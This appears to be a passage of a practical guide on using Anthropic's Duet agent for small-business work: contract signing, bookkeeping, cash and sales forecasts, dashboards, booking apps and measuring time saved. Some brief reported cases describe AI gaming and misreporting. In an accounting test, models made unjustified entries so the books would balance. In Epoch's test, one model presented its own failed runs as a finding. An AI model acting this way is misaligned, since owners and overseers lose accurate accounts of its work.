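The people named in the contract, including the owner, should sign it themselves through the link DocuSign sends them. Duet's rules require it to ask before signing documents, which suggests it could sign with approval, but neither Jayaraman's guide nor the discussion describes Claude signing for anybody. Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business* leaves the decision about what to sign to owners and their professional advisers. Signing in DocuSign also shows the owner the full contract, whereas an approval card on a phone may encourage the owner to approve it quickly.

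The small-business plugin has a skill for reviewing contracts that somebody else wrote. It summarises the contract in plain English, lists possible problems and marks up changes. This could help an owner notice a 60-day payment term before agreeing to it. The skill doesn't replace a lawyer for a lease or a large customer's contract.

After the last person signs, the owner should download the completed copy and check that it has every signature, because a contract that only the customer has signed can look finished in an inbox.

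### Tests of AI on bookkeeping

There is little direct evidence of how accurately Duet would do these tasks. Anthropic's instructions describe what Claude should do, and Intuit's announcement describes what the connector offers, but neither gives an error rate.

An older test, *Can LLMs Do Accounting?* (2025), covered a longer period. The accounting software company Penrose gave several AI models a year of financial records from a real software business and had them close the books one month at a time. The strongest models, from the Claude 4 and Grok 4 generation, stayed close to a human accountant's figures in the early months. But their mistakes carried over from month to month, and by the end of the year some balances were off by more than 15%. As the discrepancies grew, models sometimes made unjustified entries to make the books balance.

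Those models are well over a year old, and Opus 5.5 would probably do better. Chasing invoices is also easier than closing a year of accounts, because the owner can check each reminder separately. But errors could still build up in the same way when an agent can edit the books. If Duet wrongly records Tom's $60 bracket as payment for his invoice, the balance will also be wrong in November's list, and Duet will have no reason to recheck it.

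Under *month-end-prep*, Claude lists problems in the books, and the owner corrects them in QuickBooks. Claude never changes or voids a transaction itself. Duet users can give Claude the same instruction, at least until its lists have matched the books for a few month-ends.

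## Making forecasts, dashboards and web apps

Once a business's invoices and bills are in order, Duet can use them for some of the bigger jobs that Anthropic named at launch, such as forecasts and dashboards. Vonk writes that finished work, such as a financial model or dashboard, appears in a tab called Make, separate from jobs still running.

An owner can check a payment reminder in twenty seconds, but forecasts, dashboards and web apps take longer to check because their mistakes are easier to miss. A forecast can look professional and still have a wrong number in it, and a booking form can work for every customer while showing their phone numbers to strangers. The examples below follow an invented bicycle shop that sells online through Shopify, repairs bikes, and looks after a nearby hotel's rental bikes.

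### A four-week cash forecast

A cash forecast estimates how much money the business will have at the end of each week. It adds the receipts expected that week to the opening cash and subtracts the expected payments. The result is the opening cash for the following week.

Cash is not the same as profit. If the shop buys $9,000 of bikes in November, the money leaves the bank that month, even if the bikes don't sell until April.

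The owner might ask Duet:

> Make a cash forecast for the next four weeks as a spreadsheet. Start with $18,000. Take unpaid invoices and bills from QuickBooks, and use the date each customer usually pays, not the due date. I'll give you payroll, rent and tax. List every invoice and bill you counted, and use formulas for the totals.

The opening figure should come from the bank's website, because the QuickBooks balance may include checks that haven't cleared. Anthropic's personal finance feature, launched in November, can link a bank account to Claude, but it is meant for users' personal money, and it is unclear whether Duet can read the linked account. The owner also has to list payments that never arrive as bills, such as sales tax, loan repayments and their own pay.

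In this example, the shop receives $9,000 and pays $10,500 each week. The receipts for week 3 include $6,000 from the hotel.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening cash | $18,000 | $16,500 | $15,000 | $13,500 |
| Receipts | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Payments | $10,500 | $10,500 | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Closing cash | $16,500 | $15,000 | $13,500 | $12,000 |
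| Closing cash if the hotel pays in week 5 | $16,500 | $15,000 | $7,500 | $6,000 |

If the hotel pays in week 5, the shop has $6,000 left after four weeks, half the forecast amount. If nothing else changes, the shop will have $10,500 at the end of week 5 with or without the delay.

The weekly totals can also hide a shortage in the middle of a week. If the hotel pays late, the shop opens week 4 with $7,500. The account is then $3,000 overdrawn for most of the week if all the payments leave on Monday and the receipts arrive on Friday, although the table shows $6,000 at the end of the week. When cash is this tight, the owner should ask for a daily forecast of that week.

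Even if the hotel pays on time, the shop is spending $1,500 a week more than it receives, and at that rate $18,000 lasts twelve weeks. That may be normal for a bicycle shop in winter. An owner who looks only at the four-week total could miss the shortfall, so it is worth asking Duet for a thirteen-week version as well, with the later weeks marked as rough estimates.

The owner can quickly check the arithmetic. Opening cash of $18,000, plus four weeks of receipts ($36,000), minus four weeks of payments ($42,000), should leave $12,000. The owner can then change the opening cash to $19,000. If the final figure doesn't rise to $13,000, Duet has typed in a total where there should be a formula.

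Most of the serious mistakes are in the inputs. Duet may count the hotel's invoice twice, once from QuickBooks and once as an expected card payment, or it may leave out an annual insurance premium. The owner will catch many of these mistakes by reading through the three largest receipts and comparing the payments with the same month last year. At the end of each week, the owner should put the real figures beside the forecast. If customers keep paying a week later than Duet expects, the owner needs to move the remaining expected receipts a week later too.

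### Whether Claude Sheets works with Duet

Anthropic introduced its own spreadsheet, Claude Sheets, on 10 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026), Claude can create a sheet with tabs, formulas and drop-down menus from a single request, and it outlines each edit so the user can follow the changes. Sheets is in beta on all paid plans and so far has only simple functions.

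It is unclear whether Duet can create or edit Claude Sheets, since it is separate from the regular Claude app. Duet's subscribers have paid plans, which suggests they can at least open Sheets in the regular app. An owner with access can check by asking Duet for a three-row Claude Sheet and trying to edit a cell.

Duet can return a cash forecast as an ordinary spreadsheet. Claude Sheets users can export their work as an Excel file (.xlsx) or as CSV, a plain text format. Excel is the better choice for a forecast because a CSV file stores the numbers without the formulas.

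Claude can also work inside Google Sheets through an add-on, where by default it asks before each edit. Anthropic's example is a report comparing a budget with actual spending, in which Claude makes a tab for each team and flags anything over budget. An owner who has Duet make the forecast could open it there to correct it later.

### Testing a sales forecast on past months

A sales forecast is harder to get right than a four-week cash forecast, because it has to predict orders nobody has placed yet. It should at least be more accurate than the owner's quick guess. For a seasonal business like a bicycle shop, a good quick guess is last year's figure for the same month.

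The owner can test Duet's forecasts on past months. For a June forecast, the owner gives Duet sales records only through the end of May. The owner then writes down the forecast, adds June's actual sales to the file, asks for a July forecast, and so on.

The test only works if Duet can't look up the answers. If Shopify is still connected, Duet could find June's sales there, and its memory may contain them too. The most reliable method is to save a forecast now and wait for the actual sales, which takes months. A quicker way is to upload the file to a regular Claude conversation with memory and connectors off. That tests Claude's forecasting, but not how well Duet collects the data.

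These results are invented:

| Month | Actual sales | Last year's sales | Claude's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $42,000 | $38,000 | $45,000 |
| July | $46,000 | $43,000 | $44,000 |
| August | $40,000 | $41,000 | $47,000 |
| September | $35,000 | $33,000 | $37,000 |

The owner scores each method by averaging the sizes of its four monthly errors, regardless of whether they were too high or too low. Last year's figures were wrong by $4,000, $3,000, $1,000 and $2,000, an average of $2,500. Claude's forecasts were wrong by $3,000, $2,000, $7,000 and $2,000, an average of $3,500.

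Claude was closer in June and July and tied in September, but it did worse overall because of August. One bad month can decide a test this short, so testing twelve months would be better if the shop has the records. Finding out what happened in August would also help. If the shop closed for a week that month and Claude didn't know, the owner can give it the closing dates next time.

Claude's forecasts were too high in three months out of four. A shop that orders stock based on them will have unsold bikes in October, and the money it spent on those bikes won't be available for wages.

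If spring sales were 5% above the year before, an owner can also improve the simple guess by adding 5% to last year's figures, which cuts the average error to about $1,600. Claude's forecast is worth using for orders only if its average error is smaller. Otherwise, the owner can use last year's figures plus 5% and ask Duet only to keep the table up to date.

This method doesn't suit a business that sells a few large jobs. A builder with one outstanding quote for $10,000 and a 40% chance of winning the job could enter $4,000 in the forecast, but will get either $10,000 or nothing. A long-term sales estimate can usefully include such quotes if there are many of them. A cash forecast should leave them out until the customer signs.

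### Combining figures from several apps

A dashboard puts the main figures of a business on one page. Anthropic describes Duet "building dashboards with dozens of tools", but the bicycle shop's dashboard needs only Shopify, Stripe and QuickBooks.

To build a dashboard, Duet has to read a report from each app and put the records into the same period and currency. It then has to decide which records describe the same sale, add up the sales without counting any twice, and draw the charts. The charts are easy to draw, but combining the records is difficult because each app defines a sale differently.

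In this example, the shop takes online orders through Shopify and card payments for repairs through Stripe. QuickBooks has everything.

| App | What the October figure includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Online orders, with $1,800 of sales tax | $24,700 |
| Stripe | Card payments for repairs, with $600 of sales tax and $700 of deposits for November repairs | $8,300 |
| QuickBooks | All October sales before tax, including a $6,000 invoice that the hotel hasn't paid | $35,900 |

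All three figures are correct, and any of them could be labeled "revenue" on a dashboard. If Duet added them up, it would report $68,900, and the owner would probably notice that sales seemed to have nearly doubled. Adding only Shopify and Stripe gives $33,000, which is also wrong but looks plausible, so the error could go unnoticed for a year.

The owner can avoid this by defining the word in the request:

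> Build a dashboard of October revenue. Revenue means goods sold and repairs finished in October, before sales tax, whether or not the customer has paid. Show online sales, repairs and the hotel separately. Under each figure, say which app and report it came from and when you read it.

Then the owner should reconcile one total by hand, accounting for the whole difference between two sources. Subtracting $1,800 of tax from Shopify's $24,700 leaves $22,900 of online sales. Subtracting $600 of tax and $700 of deposits from Stripe's $8,300 leaves $7,000 of repairs. Those two amounts plus the hotel's $6,000 come to $35,900, which matches QuickBooks.

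If the two totals differ by $240, for example, the owner can look for an order or refund of that amount. Orders placed late on 31 October are a common cause, because one app may date them in Chicago time and another in UTC, the international standard, which puts them in November. Card fees are another common cause. If the bookkeeper enters Stripe's bank deposits as sales, the sales total in QuickBooks will be too low by the amount of the fees.

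Other shops will need a different calculation. If a shop's online orders also go through its Stripe account, each order appears in both apps, and Duet must count it only once. The bookkeeping method also matters, because under cash accounting QuickBooks leaves out the hotel's $6,000 until the hotel pays. Reconciling one month takes perhaps half an hour, and the owner needs to repeat it only after connecting a new app or changing how the shop takes payments.

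### Whether a finished dashboard updates itself

Claude can build dashboards that it keeps current as the data changes. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) introduced this feature, Claude Dashboards, on 8 October, nearly two weeks before Duet. Each chart shows when it was last refreshed, and clicking a number shows the query behind it, the exact instruction that fetched the data. Anthropic's examples are mostly databases that larger companies use, such as Snowflake and BigQuery, but the feature also works with other connectors, including Salesforce. On 10 November, Anthropic took the feature out of beta and renamed it Claude Data.

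It is unclear whether a dashboard from Duet is a live page or a snapshot of the figures at the time it was built. Anthropic says only that Duet builds a dashboard, "then shares when it's done".

The meeting-recorder company tl;dv built a Claude dashboard from nine recorded sales calls and scored every line against an answer key. tl;dv's *Claude Dashboards and Live Artifacts* found the dashboard useful for a one-off look at possible sales, but less useful if it had to stay current or the user needed to know exactly what had gone into it. The test doesn't cover Duet, and tl;dv used its own connector.

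An owner can check whether a dashboard updates itself by noting the online sales figure, waiting for a new order and reopening the page. If the figure hasn't changed by the next day, the dashboard is a snapshot. The owner can then ask Duet to rebuild it every Monday and put the date of the data at the top.

A live dashboard needs checking too. If the Shopify sign-in expires on Tuesday, the page may keep showing Tuesday's total, and by Friday sales will seem to have stopped. When a figure looks strange, the refresh time is the first thing to check.

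Claude's dashboards are artifacts, Anthropic's name for the pages, documents and small apps that Claude makes. Anthropic's *Share artifacts* explains that an artifact that reads from connected apps uses the viewer's connections, not the owner's. A bookkeeper without access to the shop's Shopify account would see an error instead of the sales figures. This protects the shop's data, but an owner who only wants the bookkeeper to see October's figures is better off sending a PDF or spreadsheet.

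### Presentations and Canva designs

The investor deck in Anthropic's café demonstration has 12 slides, including the third-quarter results. Duet asks the user to look at slides 6 and 9. When the user says slide 6 is too busy, Duet splits it into one slide on revenue per café and another on margin per café. The user then asks Duet to send the deck.

The exchange goes from slide 6 to the email without returning to slide 9, which Duet had just flagged. After the split, that slide is presumably slide 10, which makes it even easier to forget. An owner in the same position could ask Duet to list every open question before it drafts the email.

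Margin per café also involves more judgement than revenue per café, because the company has to decide how to divide shared costs, such as the head office and a central bakery. A different split could turn a profitable café into a loss-making one. The owner should know which costs the figure includes before an investor asks. Duet can use a deck's speaker notes to give the source of each number, and the owner can check the most important numbers against the accounts.

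The draft email includes a link to the data room, the online folder of documents that investors read before they decide. The folder has 25 of the 26 expected documents, and the missing one is a set of board minutes that the user hasn't approved. Before sending a link like this, a business owner should check the recipient's name and open the link to see what is in the folder.

Duet could use Canva, an online design tool, for material that has to match a shop's branding. Anthropic says Claude's Canva connector can outline a presentation and then adjust its branding and design. The bicycle shop might ask for a poster with winter repair prices. Claude can fill in the design, but the owner should export it and check the prices, dates and phone number at full size before paying for 500 copies.

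### From a written specification to a booking form

A web app is a program that people use in a browser. An owner who can't program can still describe one, and the quality of the description matters a great deal, because Duet will fill every gap with a guess. For a repair booking form, the bicycle shop's specification might be:

- Customers choose a repair, a day and a drop-off time, and leave a name, email address and phone number.
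- The workshop takes six bikes a day, Tuesday to Saturday. When a day is full, nobody else can book it.
- The customer gets a confirmation email, and the shop gets a copy.
- Customers can cancel with a link in that email. They can't see anybody else's booking.
- Staff sign in to see all the bookings. The app deletes customers' details after 90 days.
- If anything fails, the page shows the shop's phone number.

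Before building a booking app, the owner should check whether a ready-made service already does the job. These services usually charge a monthly fee, but the company that sells the service also fixes it. Building an app makes more sense if the shop needs something unusual, such as a form that works out whether a spare part will arrive before the chosen day.

The next step is a prototype that people can click through but that doesn't save real bookings. The owner can try it with two or three customers at the counter. If they can't tell "tune-up" from "full service", the wording is much easier to change now than after launch.

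When the prototype works, Duet can build the app itself, with a database for the bookings. The owner then tests it against the specification, line by line, using invented customers. The tests should include things that ought to fail, such as booking a seventh bike on a full day, choosing a Monday, leaving the phone number blank, and pressing the button twice. Two people with two phones should also try to take the last place at the same moment, because an app can pass every test with one user and still accept both bookings.

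There is little independent evidence of how well Duet does this. fig.blue's *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (2026) is a user's account of writing software with it. The author, who has no connection with Anthropic, gives each Duet channel access only to the code for related projects. The coding takes place in sandboxes, which are isolated cloud environments, and he mostly uses the desktop app to test and publish at the end. He likes Duet a great deal but reports glitches, including one in which Duet wasn't properly connected to a project's code.

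He also writes that he already preferred to organise his agents this way. An owner who has never used a code repository would have more to learn, and Duet might have to explain each step.

### Where the app runs and who can open it

Duet can build web apps, but Anthropic has not made clear where they run. A small app could be an artifact, which runs inside Claude. A bigger one could be ordinary code that the owner publishes through a hosting company.

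The difference decides whether customers can use the app at all. According to Anthropic, artifacts start private, and people generally need a Claude account to open a shared one. Anthropic's sharing guide covers artifacts from chats, templates and Claude Code and doesn't mention Duet, so its rules may not all apply. For a Pro or Max subscriber, the options look like this:

| Where the app runs | Who can open it |
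|---|---|
| Private artifact | Only the owner |
| Artifact shared by link | Anybody with the link and a Claude account, unless the artifact uses Claude or connected apps |
| Artifact shared by email (beta) | Up to 50 invited people, each with a Claude account |
| Older type of artifact, published from a chat | Anybody with the link, without an account |
| Outside hosting company | Anybody on the web, or whoever the app allows |

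A customer with a flat tire won't create a Claude account to book a repair. The older type of artifact doesn't require one. But if the owner unpublishes it, even to fix a spelling mistake, Claude permanently deletes its stored data, including any bookings, and the owner can't publish the same artifact again.

Artifacts can also have shared storage, which everyone who opens them can see. This is useful for a job list that the shop's mechanics tick off together, but in a public booking form it could show customers each other's names and phone numbers.

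The shop should therefore host the booking form with an outside company. Anthropic's *Netlify Enterprise* advertises Netlify, one such company, in the Claude Marketplace for people who build apps with Claude. The listing is for Netlify's enterprise product, which is more than a booking form needs, and many companies offer cheaper hosting. Whichever company the shop uses, the owner should open the account and register the web address in the shop's name. Otherwise the shop could lose its form if the relative or contractor who set it up moves on.

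Artifacts are better suited to tools that only the owner or staff use, such as a calculator for the price of a wheel. Since 24 November, users have been able to open artifacts like ordinary computer programs, according to Anthropic's *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026). The feature, which is in beta in Claude's desktop apps, could put the calculator on the workshop's PC, but it wouldn't give customers a booking page.

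An owner who runs Duet from a phone may also have trouble finding the sharing settings. Users can't change them in Claude's iOS and Android apps and have to use the web or desktop version.

### Security flaws in AI-built apps

Veracode, a company that sells software security testing, gave more than 100 AI models 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Each task had a safe solution and an unsafe one, and the models' code had a security flaw in 45% of the tests. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was not much safer.

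Veracode chose tasks where a mistake was likely, and a complete app involves many such choices, so the 45% figure isn't the share of AI-built apps with a flaw. A scan from the spring of 2025 is more relevant to an owner. Matt Palmer and a colleague at Replit, which makes tools for building software with AI, examined 1,645 apps that people had made with a rival service, Lovable. In 170 of them, about 10%, outsiders could read information about the users, such as names and email addresses. Replit had a commercial interest in the result. The scan also looked for only one kind of problem, so the share of apps with any serious flaw was probably higher.

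In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported a similar mistake at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which had left its database open to anyone. The database contained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Moltbook's founder had said that he didn't write any of the code himself.

A booking page usually contains a key that lets the customer's browser contact the database. This is safe if the database has rules about who may read which records. Without those rules, someone can take the key from the page and request every booking. The rules are easy to leave out because the form looks normal without them, both to customers and to the owner who tests it.

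All these findings are about models older than Opus 5.5, and none of the apps were built with Duet. Duet's apps may well be safer, but there is no published figure for them.

An owner can check whether a booking app lets one customer see another's details. The owner makes two invented bookings, then opens the first booking's cancellation link in a private browser window. If the web address ends in a number such as 1042, the owner changes the number to 1043. If the second customer's details appear, the app isn't ready. An app that passes this simple test may still be vulnerable to harder attacks.

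A second AI review can find more problems. Vonk has a separate agent read his finished articles because it didn't write them, and the same idea works for code. Duet's channels share a memory, so a new conversation in the regular Claude app is a better place for the review. The owner should ask who can read, change and delete each kind of record, and how the database enforces those permissions, because "Is this secure?" is too vague.

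### Keeping the app working

Somebody has to maintain a booking form, because the email service may change its settings, the shop's hours change at Christmas, and the app's software packages need security updates. The shop may not notice when the form breaks, since a week without online bookings looks much like a quiet week. Making a test booking every Monday and checking that the confirmation email arrives would reveal most failures.

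Duet is still a research preview, so the owner should keep a copy of the code and a regular backup of the bookings outside it. If the app runs with an ordinary hosting company, another developer or AI tool can take it over.

If the form itself uses Claude, for example to suggest a repair from a customer's description, each request costs money beyond the owner's normal subscription. Anthropic has included monthly credits for such apps in its Max and Team plans since October. An owner who publishes such a form should set a spending limit, because a prankster could send it thousands of descriptions in a night.

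### When to pay for a review

A developer should review the booking form before it goes live, because it stores strangers' names and phone numbers. A developer should also review any app that takes payments, has customer logins or can change records in a connected app. For health records or children's details, the shop should probably use an established service instead. The developer will work faster if the owner provides the specification, the code and a list of the tests already run.

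An accountant should check a forecast before it goes to a bank or an investor, or before the owner relies on it to hire someone or sign a lease. The owner should also ask the accountant once how to treat deposits, gift cards and sales tax in the dashboard, since Duet will apply the answer every month. If a forecast shows the account running out of money, the owner should call the accountant that week, while there is still time to talk to the bank.

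For a four-week forecast that only the owner reads, or a wheel-price calculator on the workshop's PC, the owner's own checks are enough.

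## How well it does the work and whether it saves time

Owners pay for Duet mainly to save time, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much it saves. Duet's users have so far shared impressions, and the careful tests of AI at work cover other models and other jobs. Both are some help in deciding which tasks to give Duet first, but an owner would need to time the work in their own business to find out whether Duet saves time there.

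### What Duet's users report

Many people who have written about Duet, including Bonifacic and Vonk, hadn't used it, and the two users Dotson named work for Anthropic.

fig.blue is an exception. Its author, a software developer, published his review on 29 October, eight days after the launch, so he had probably used Duet for about a week. He had already put serious effort into several other assistants, including Muse and Dots, and found Duet the first that was "more useful than tedious". It answers quickly even when the work behind the answer is still running, and its replies are short. It also creates and organises its own channels, which saves him from keeping track of dozens of separate conversations. He writes that Duet is already replacing most of his other AI routines.

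His main connected service is GitHub, and he doesn't mention invoices, customers or a calendar. Duet has never asked him for a password, because it uses connectors when it can, so his review is little evidence of how well the cloud browser would handle a wholesaler's order form. He also doesn't say which plan he has, how much of its allowance Duet used, or how many tasks went wrong.

One glitch he reports is that threads sometimes run without appearing on the screen. A programmer who starts the same job twice wastes some of the allowance, but a florist who thinks Duet never started on an order, and asks again, could end up with two deliveries of roses. It is safer to ask Duet what it is working on before repeating a request.

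The review doesn't establish which of the three assistants an owner should choose. The author prefers Dots for spoken conversation and thinks Muse may suit other people better, but he doesn't describe giving all three the same task. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Radochia (2026) chose Muse "for now" and didn't include Duet.

Reviews of Anthropic's earlier products cover more ordinary office work. Tech Brew (2026) tried Claude Cowork in January, when it cost at least $100 a month, and concluded that it wasn't worth that much but might be worth $20. The reviewer also found the permission requests at nearly every step cumbersome. Duet is available on the $20 plan and requires permission less often, so in principle it removes both objections. But users spend some of the time this saves checking the steps they weren't asked to approve.

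VentureBeat reported that in early hands-on tests, Claude succeeded about half the time when it operated a Mac by looking at the screen and clicking. Duet uses a newer model and a browser built for it, so it should do better. An owner should time browser tasks separately from connector tasks, because good results with QuickBooks are weak evidence of how well Duet will handle a county website.

### How Claude did in tests of real work

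The most careful recent test comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tried to automate its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six leading models each got 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

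Epoch graded the results against the standard it applies to its staff, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call that a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Similarly, a builder's quote with the right customer, dates and description but the wrong price meets most of the requirements, but the builder can't send it.

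The mistakes were not always obvious. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their word budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An agent preparing a sales report could make a similar mistake if it read only half a month of orders and reported that sales had halved. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

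The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding or data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The newest models improved on this in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. The models also tended to rely on their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better work by people. This gives an owner good reason not to treat Duet's assessment of its own forecast as a check.

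These scores can't be applied directly to Duet, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5. On Epoch's general index of AI ability, Opus 5.5 scored 169, between Fable 5.1 at 166 and Fable 5.2, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put at 174. But the index is a poor guide to a model's score on real jobs, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on it and 17 points apart on the work tasks. Opus 5.5's index score is therefore not enough to conclude that it would score between 65% and 82% on those tasks.

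The choice of model may not matter much for routine work. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but is worth using for long or difficult tasks. An owner might therefore leave the reminders to Duet and, if their plan includes Fable 5.2 in the regular Claude app, try the booking form there.

Epoch's tasks are also harder than most of what a small business would give Duet. Listing overdue invoices, for example, is short and well defined, and the owner can correct Duet halfway through. But deciding which of 120 messages can wait until tomorrow is closer to the open-ended work the models did badly on.

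The Remote Labor Index is a closer match for complete jobs such as a web app or a data analysis. It consists of real freelance projects, and human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often the AI's work was at least as good. The best agent reached 2.5% of projects when the index first came out. Later, Fable 5 reached 15.8% and Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%.

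These figures are much lower than Epoch's partly because each project is graded pass or fail. Many of the projects involve animation, architecture or audio, which few owners would ask Duet for. Opus 5.5 is also newer than either model and probably does better. Even so, an owner who asks Duet for a finished web app should expect several rounds of corrections.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic's own experiments with a small shop involved easier work but more awkward customers. In the first, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a snack and drink shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

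The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and let employees talk it into one discount after another.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase that used newer models and better tools, including proper records of stock and customers. Weeks with a loss became rare. Much of the improvement came from making Claude follow a procedure, such as looking up the price and delivery time before answering a customer. Claude was still easy to persuade. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, Claude was keen until somebody pointed out that American law bans trading onion futures.

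Opus 5.5 is several generations newer than those models, and Duet works for an owner who can overrule it, so those models' losses don't predict how Duet will do. But a fixed procedure probably still helps. For example, "Look up the current price in Shopify before you quote one" is a better instruction for Duet than "be careful with prices".

### Calculating the time saved

Duet saves time only if checking and repairing its work takes less time than doing the work by hand. For one week, the calculation is:

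> Time saved = (tasks × minutes by hand) − (tasks × minutes of review) − (errors × minutes per repair)

In an invented example, a business gives Duet 20 tasks a week that would take 12 minutes each by hand, or 240 minutes in total. The owner spends 4 minutes reviewing each one, or 80 minutes in total. Two of the tasks go wrong and take 30 minutes each to fix. The owner saves 240 − 80 − 60 = 100 minutes that week.

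With six errors, the repairs take 180 minutes, and the owner loses 20 minutes overall even though Duet got 14 of the 20 tasks right. The break-even error rate is the time saved on a correct task divided by the time it takes to repair a wrong one. Here that is 8 minutes divided by 30, so Duet can get about 27% of the tasks wrong before the owner loses time.

Small tasks leave much less room for error. If a reply takes 3 minutes to write by hand and 2 minutes to review, a correct one saves one minute. If an error still takes 30 minutes to fix, one error in 30 replies cancels the benefit. Longer tasks that are quick to check, such as finding a time that suits four people, usually save more, though owners may be inclined to start with tiny tasks because they seem safe.

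Review time should include writing the request, answering Duet's questions, and reading alerts that turn out not to matter. Setup also takes time. If an owner spends three hours connecting apps and writing instructions, and Duet saves 100 minutes a week, recovering those hours takes nearly two weeks.

To estimate the time saved, the owner also has to be honest about how much of the work they would have done by hand. In Anthropic's café demonstration, Duet reads the biographies of six investors and their last three consumer deals, then prepares a summary that takes two minutes to read. A busy owner might otherwise have read one biography in the taxi. The summary may well improve the meeting, but it hasn't saved that owner the three hours the full research would have taken.

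The formula leaves out errors that nobody notices. If the owner halves the review time to 2 minutes per task, the 20 tasks appear to save another 40 minutes. But a quicker review will let more mistakes through, and those lose the business money or a customer rather than time. It makes sense to shorten the review only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

### The subscription and its limits

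To compare the time saved with the price, the owner needs an hourly value for their time. The table uses $60 an hour, so each minute is worth a dollar, and converts monthly prices to weekly ones. Averaged over a year, Pro is about $5 a week, Max about $23 and Ultra about $46. Ultra is listed only for its price, because Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the renamed plan includes Duet.

| Errors a week | Time saved | Gain on Pro ($20 a month) | Gain on Max ($100) | Gain on Ultra ($200) |
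|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 minutes | $95 | $77 | $54 |
| 4 | 40 minutes | $35 | $17 | −$6 |
| 6 | −20 minutes | −$25 | −$43 | −$66 |

Errors matter more than the subscription price. Two extra errors a week cost the owner $60, while moving from Pro to Max costs about $18. An owner who already pays for Claude for other reasons can leave the subscription out of the calculation, since Duet costs nothing extra during the preview.

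The price could still matter indirectly, because Duet shares its usage allowance with the rest of Claude. For example, a landscaper on Pro might normally use 70% of the weekly allowance to write proposals. If Duet's background checks take another 20% and its tasks take 25%, the total is 115%, and the allowance runs out about a day early. The landscaper then has to do without both Duet and help on proposals, or pay for Max.

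Duet's background checks may stop when the allowance runs out, so an owner close to the limit should go back to checking the inbox personally.

There are no published figures for how quickly Duet uses up a plan. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected complaints about Claude's limits from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in August, two months before Duet came out. The AI Downside exists to document the drawbacks of AI, so it had no reason to look for satisfied customers. Programming also tends to use far more of an allowance than checking an inbox a few times. Still, the complaints suggest that anyone planning to have Duet build a web app on Pro should watch the allowance closely.

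An owner can estimate how much of the weekly allowance the background checks use by noting the usage shown in Claude's settings on Saturday evening, giving Claude and Duet no tasks, and looking again on Monday morning. If the checks used 4% in those 36 hours, they would use about 19% in a full week. The real figure may be higher because there is more email to read on weekdays. The estimate won't work if the allowance resets during that time.

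Pro and Max subscribers may also run into a limit on usage in any five-hour period. Anthropic removed that limit for verified Ultra subscribers in late October, which implies that the cheaper plans still have it. A large job started at nine could therefore delay the reminders that the owner wanted at eleven, so the evening is a better time for large jobs such as dashboards.

### A two-week trial

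A fair trial needs tasks that come up often, have a clear right answer and can wait an hour if Duet gets them wrong. Arranging meetings, drafting payment reminders and replying to routine questions are good candidates for most small firms. Forecasts and web apps come up too rarely for the owner to learn much from them in two weeks. Payroll and anything involving a customer's health should be left out of the trial.

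Before the trial starts, the owner needs to know how long these tasks take by hand. People tend to overestimate the time they spend on tasks they dislike, so it is better to time five or six of each kind with a phone. During the trial, the owner could also keep doing every third task that arrives by hand. This prevents the owner from giving Duet only the easy ones, and shows whether the fortnight was unusually busy.

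For each task, the owner writes down the time spent on the request and the review, anything that was wrong, and how long it took to fix. A line in a notebook is enough:

> Tuesday. Meeting with Priya and Luis. 3 minutes. Wrong time zone, found before sending. 2 minutes to fix.

The owner should also log whether each mistake reached a customer and how much of the allowance is left at the end of each day. Duet shouldn't keep the log. All messages wait for approval during the trial.

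After two weeks, the results might look like this:

| Kind of task | Number | By hand | Request and review | Errors and repairs | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging meetings | 16 | 240 minutes | 48 minutes | 1 error, 20 minutes | 172 minutes |
| Payment reminders | 10 | 120 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 error, 45 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Routine replies | 14 | 56 minutes | 42 minutes | 2 errors, 40 minutes | −26 minutes |
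| Total | 40 | 416 minutes | 140 minutes | 4 errors, 105 minutes | 171 minutes |

The owner saved almost three hours over the fortnight, nearly all of it on meetings. Delegating routine replies lost time, because they are quick to write and take almost as long to check. If the owner goes back to writing those, the saving rises to 3 hours 17 minutes.

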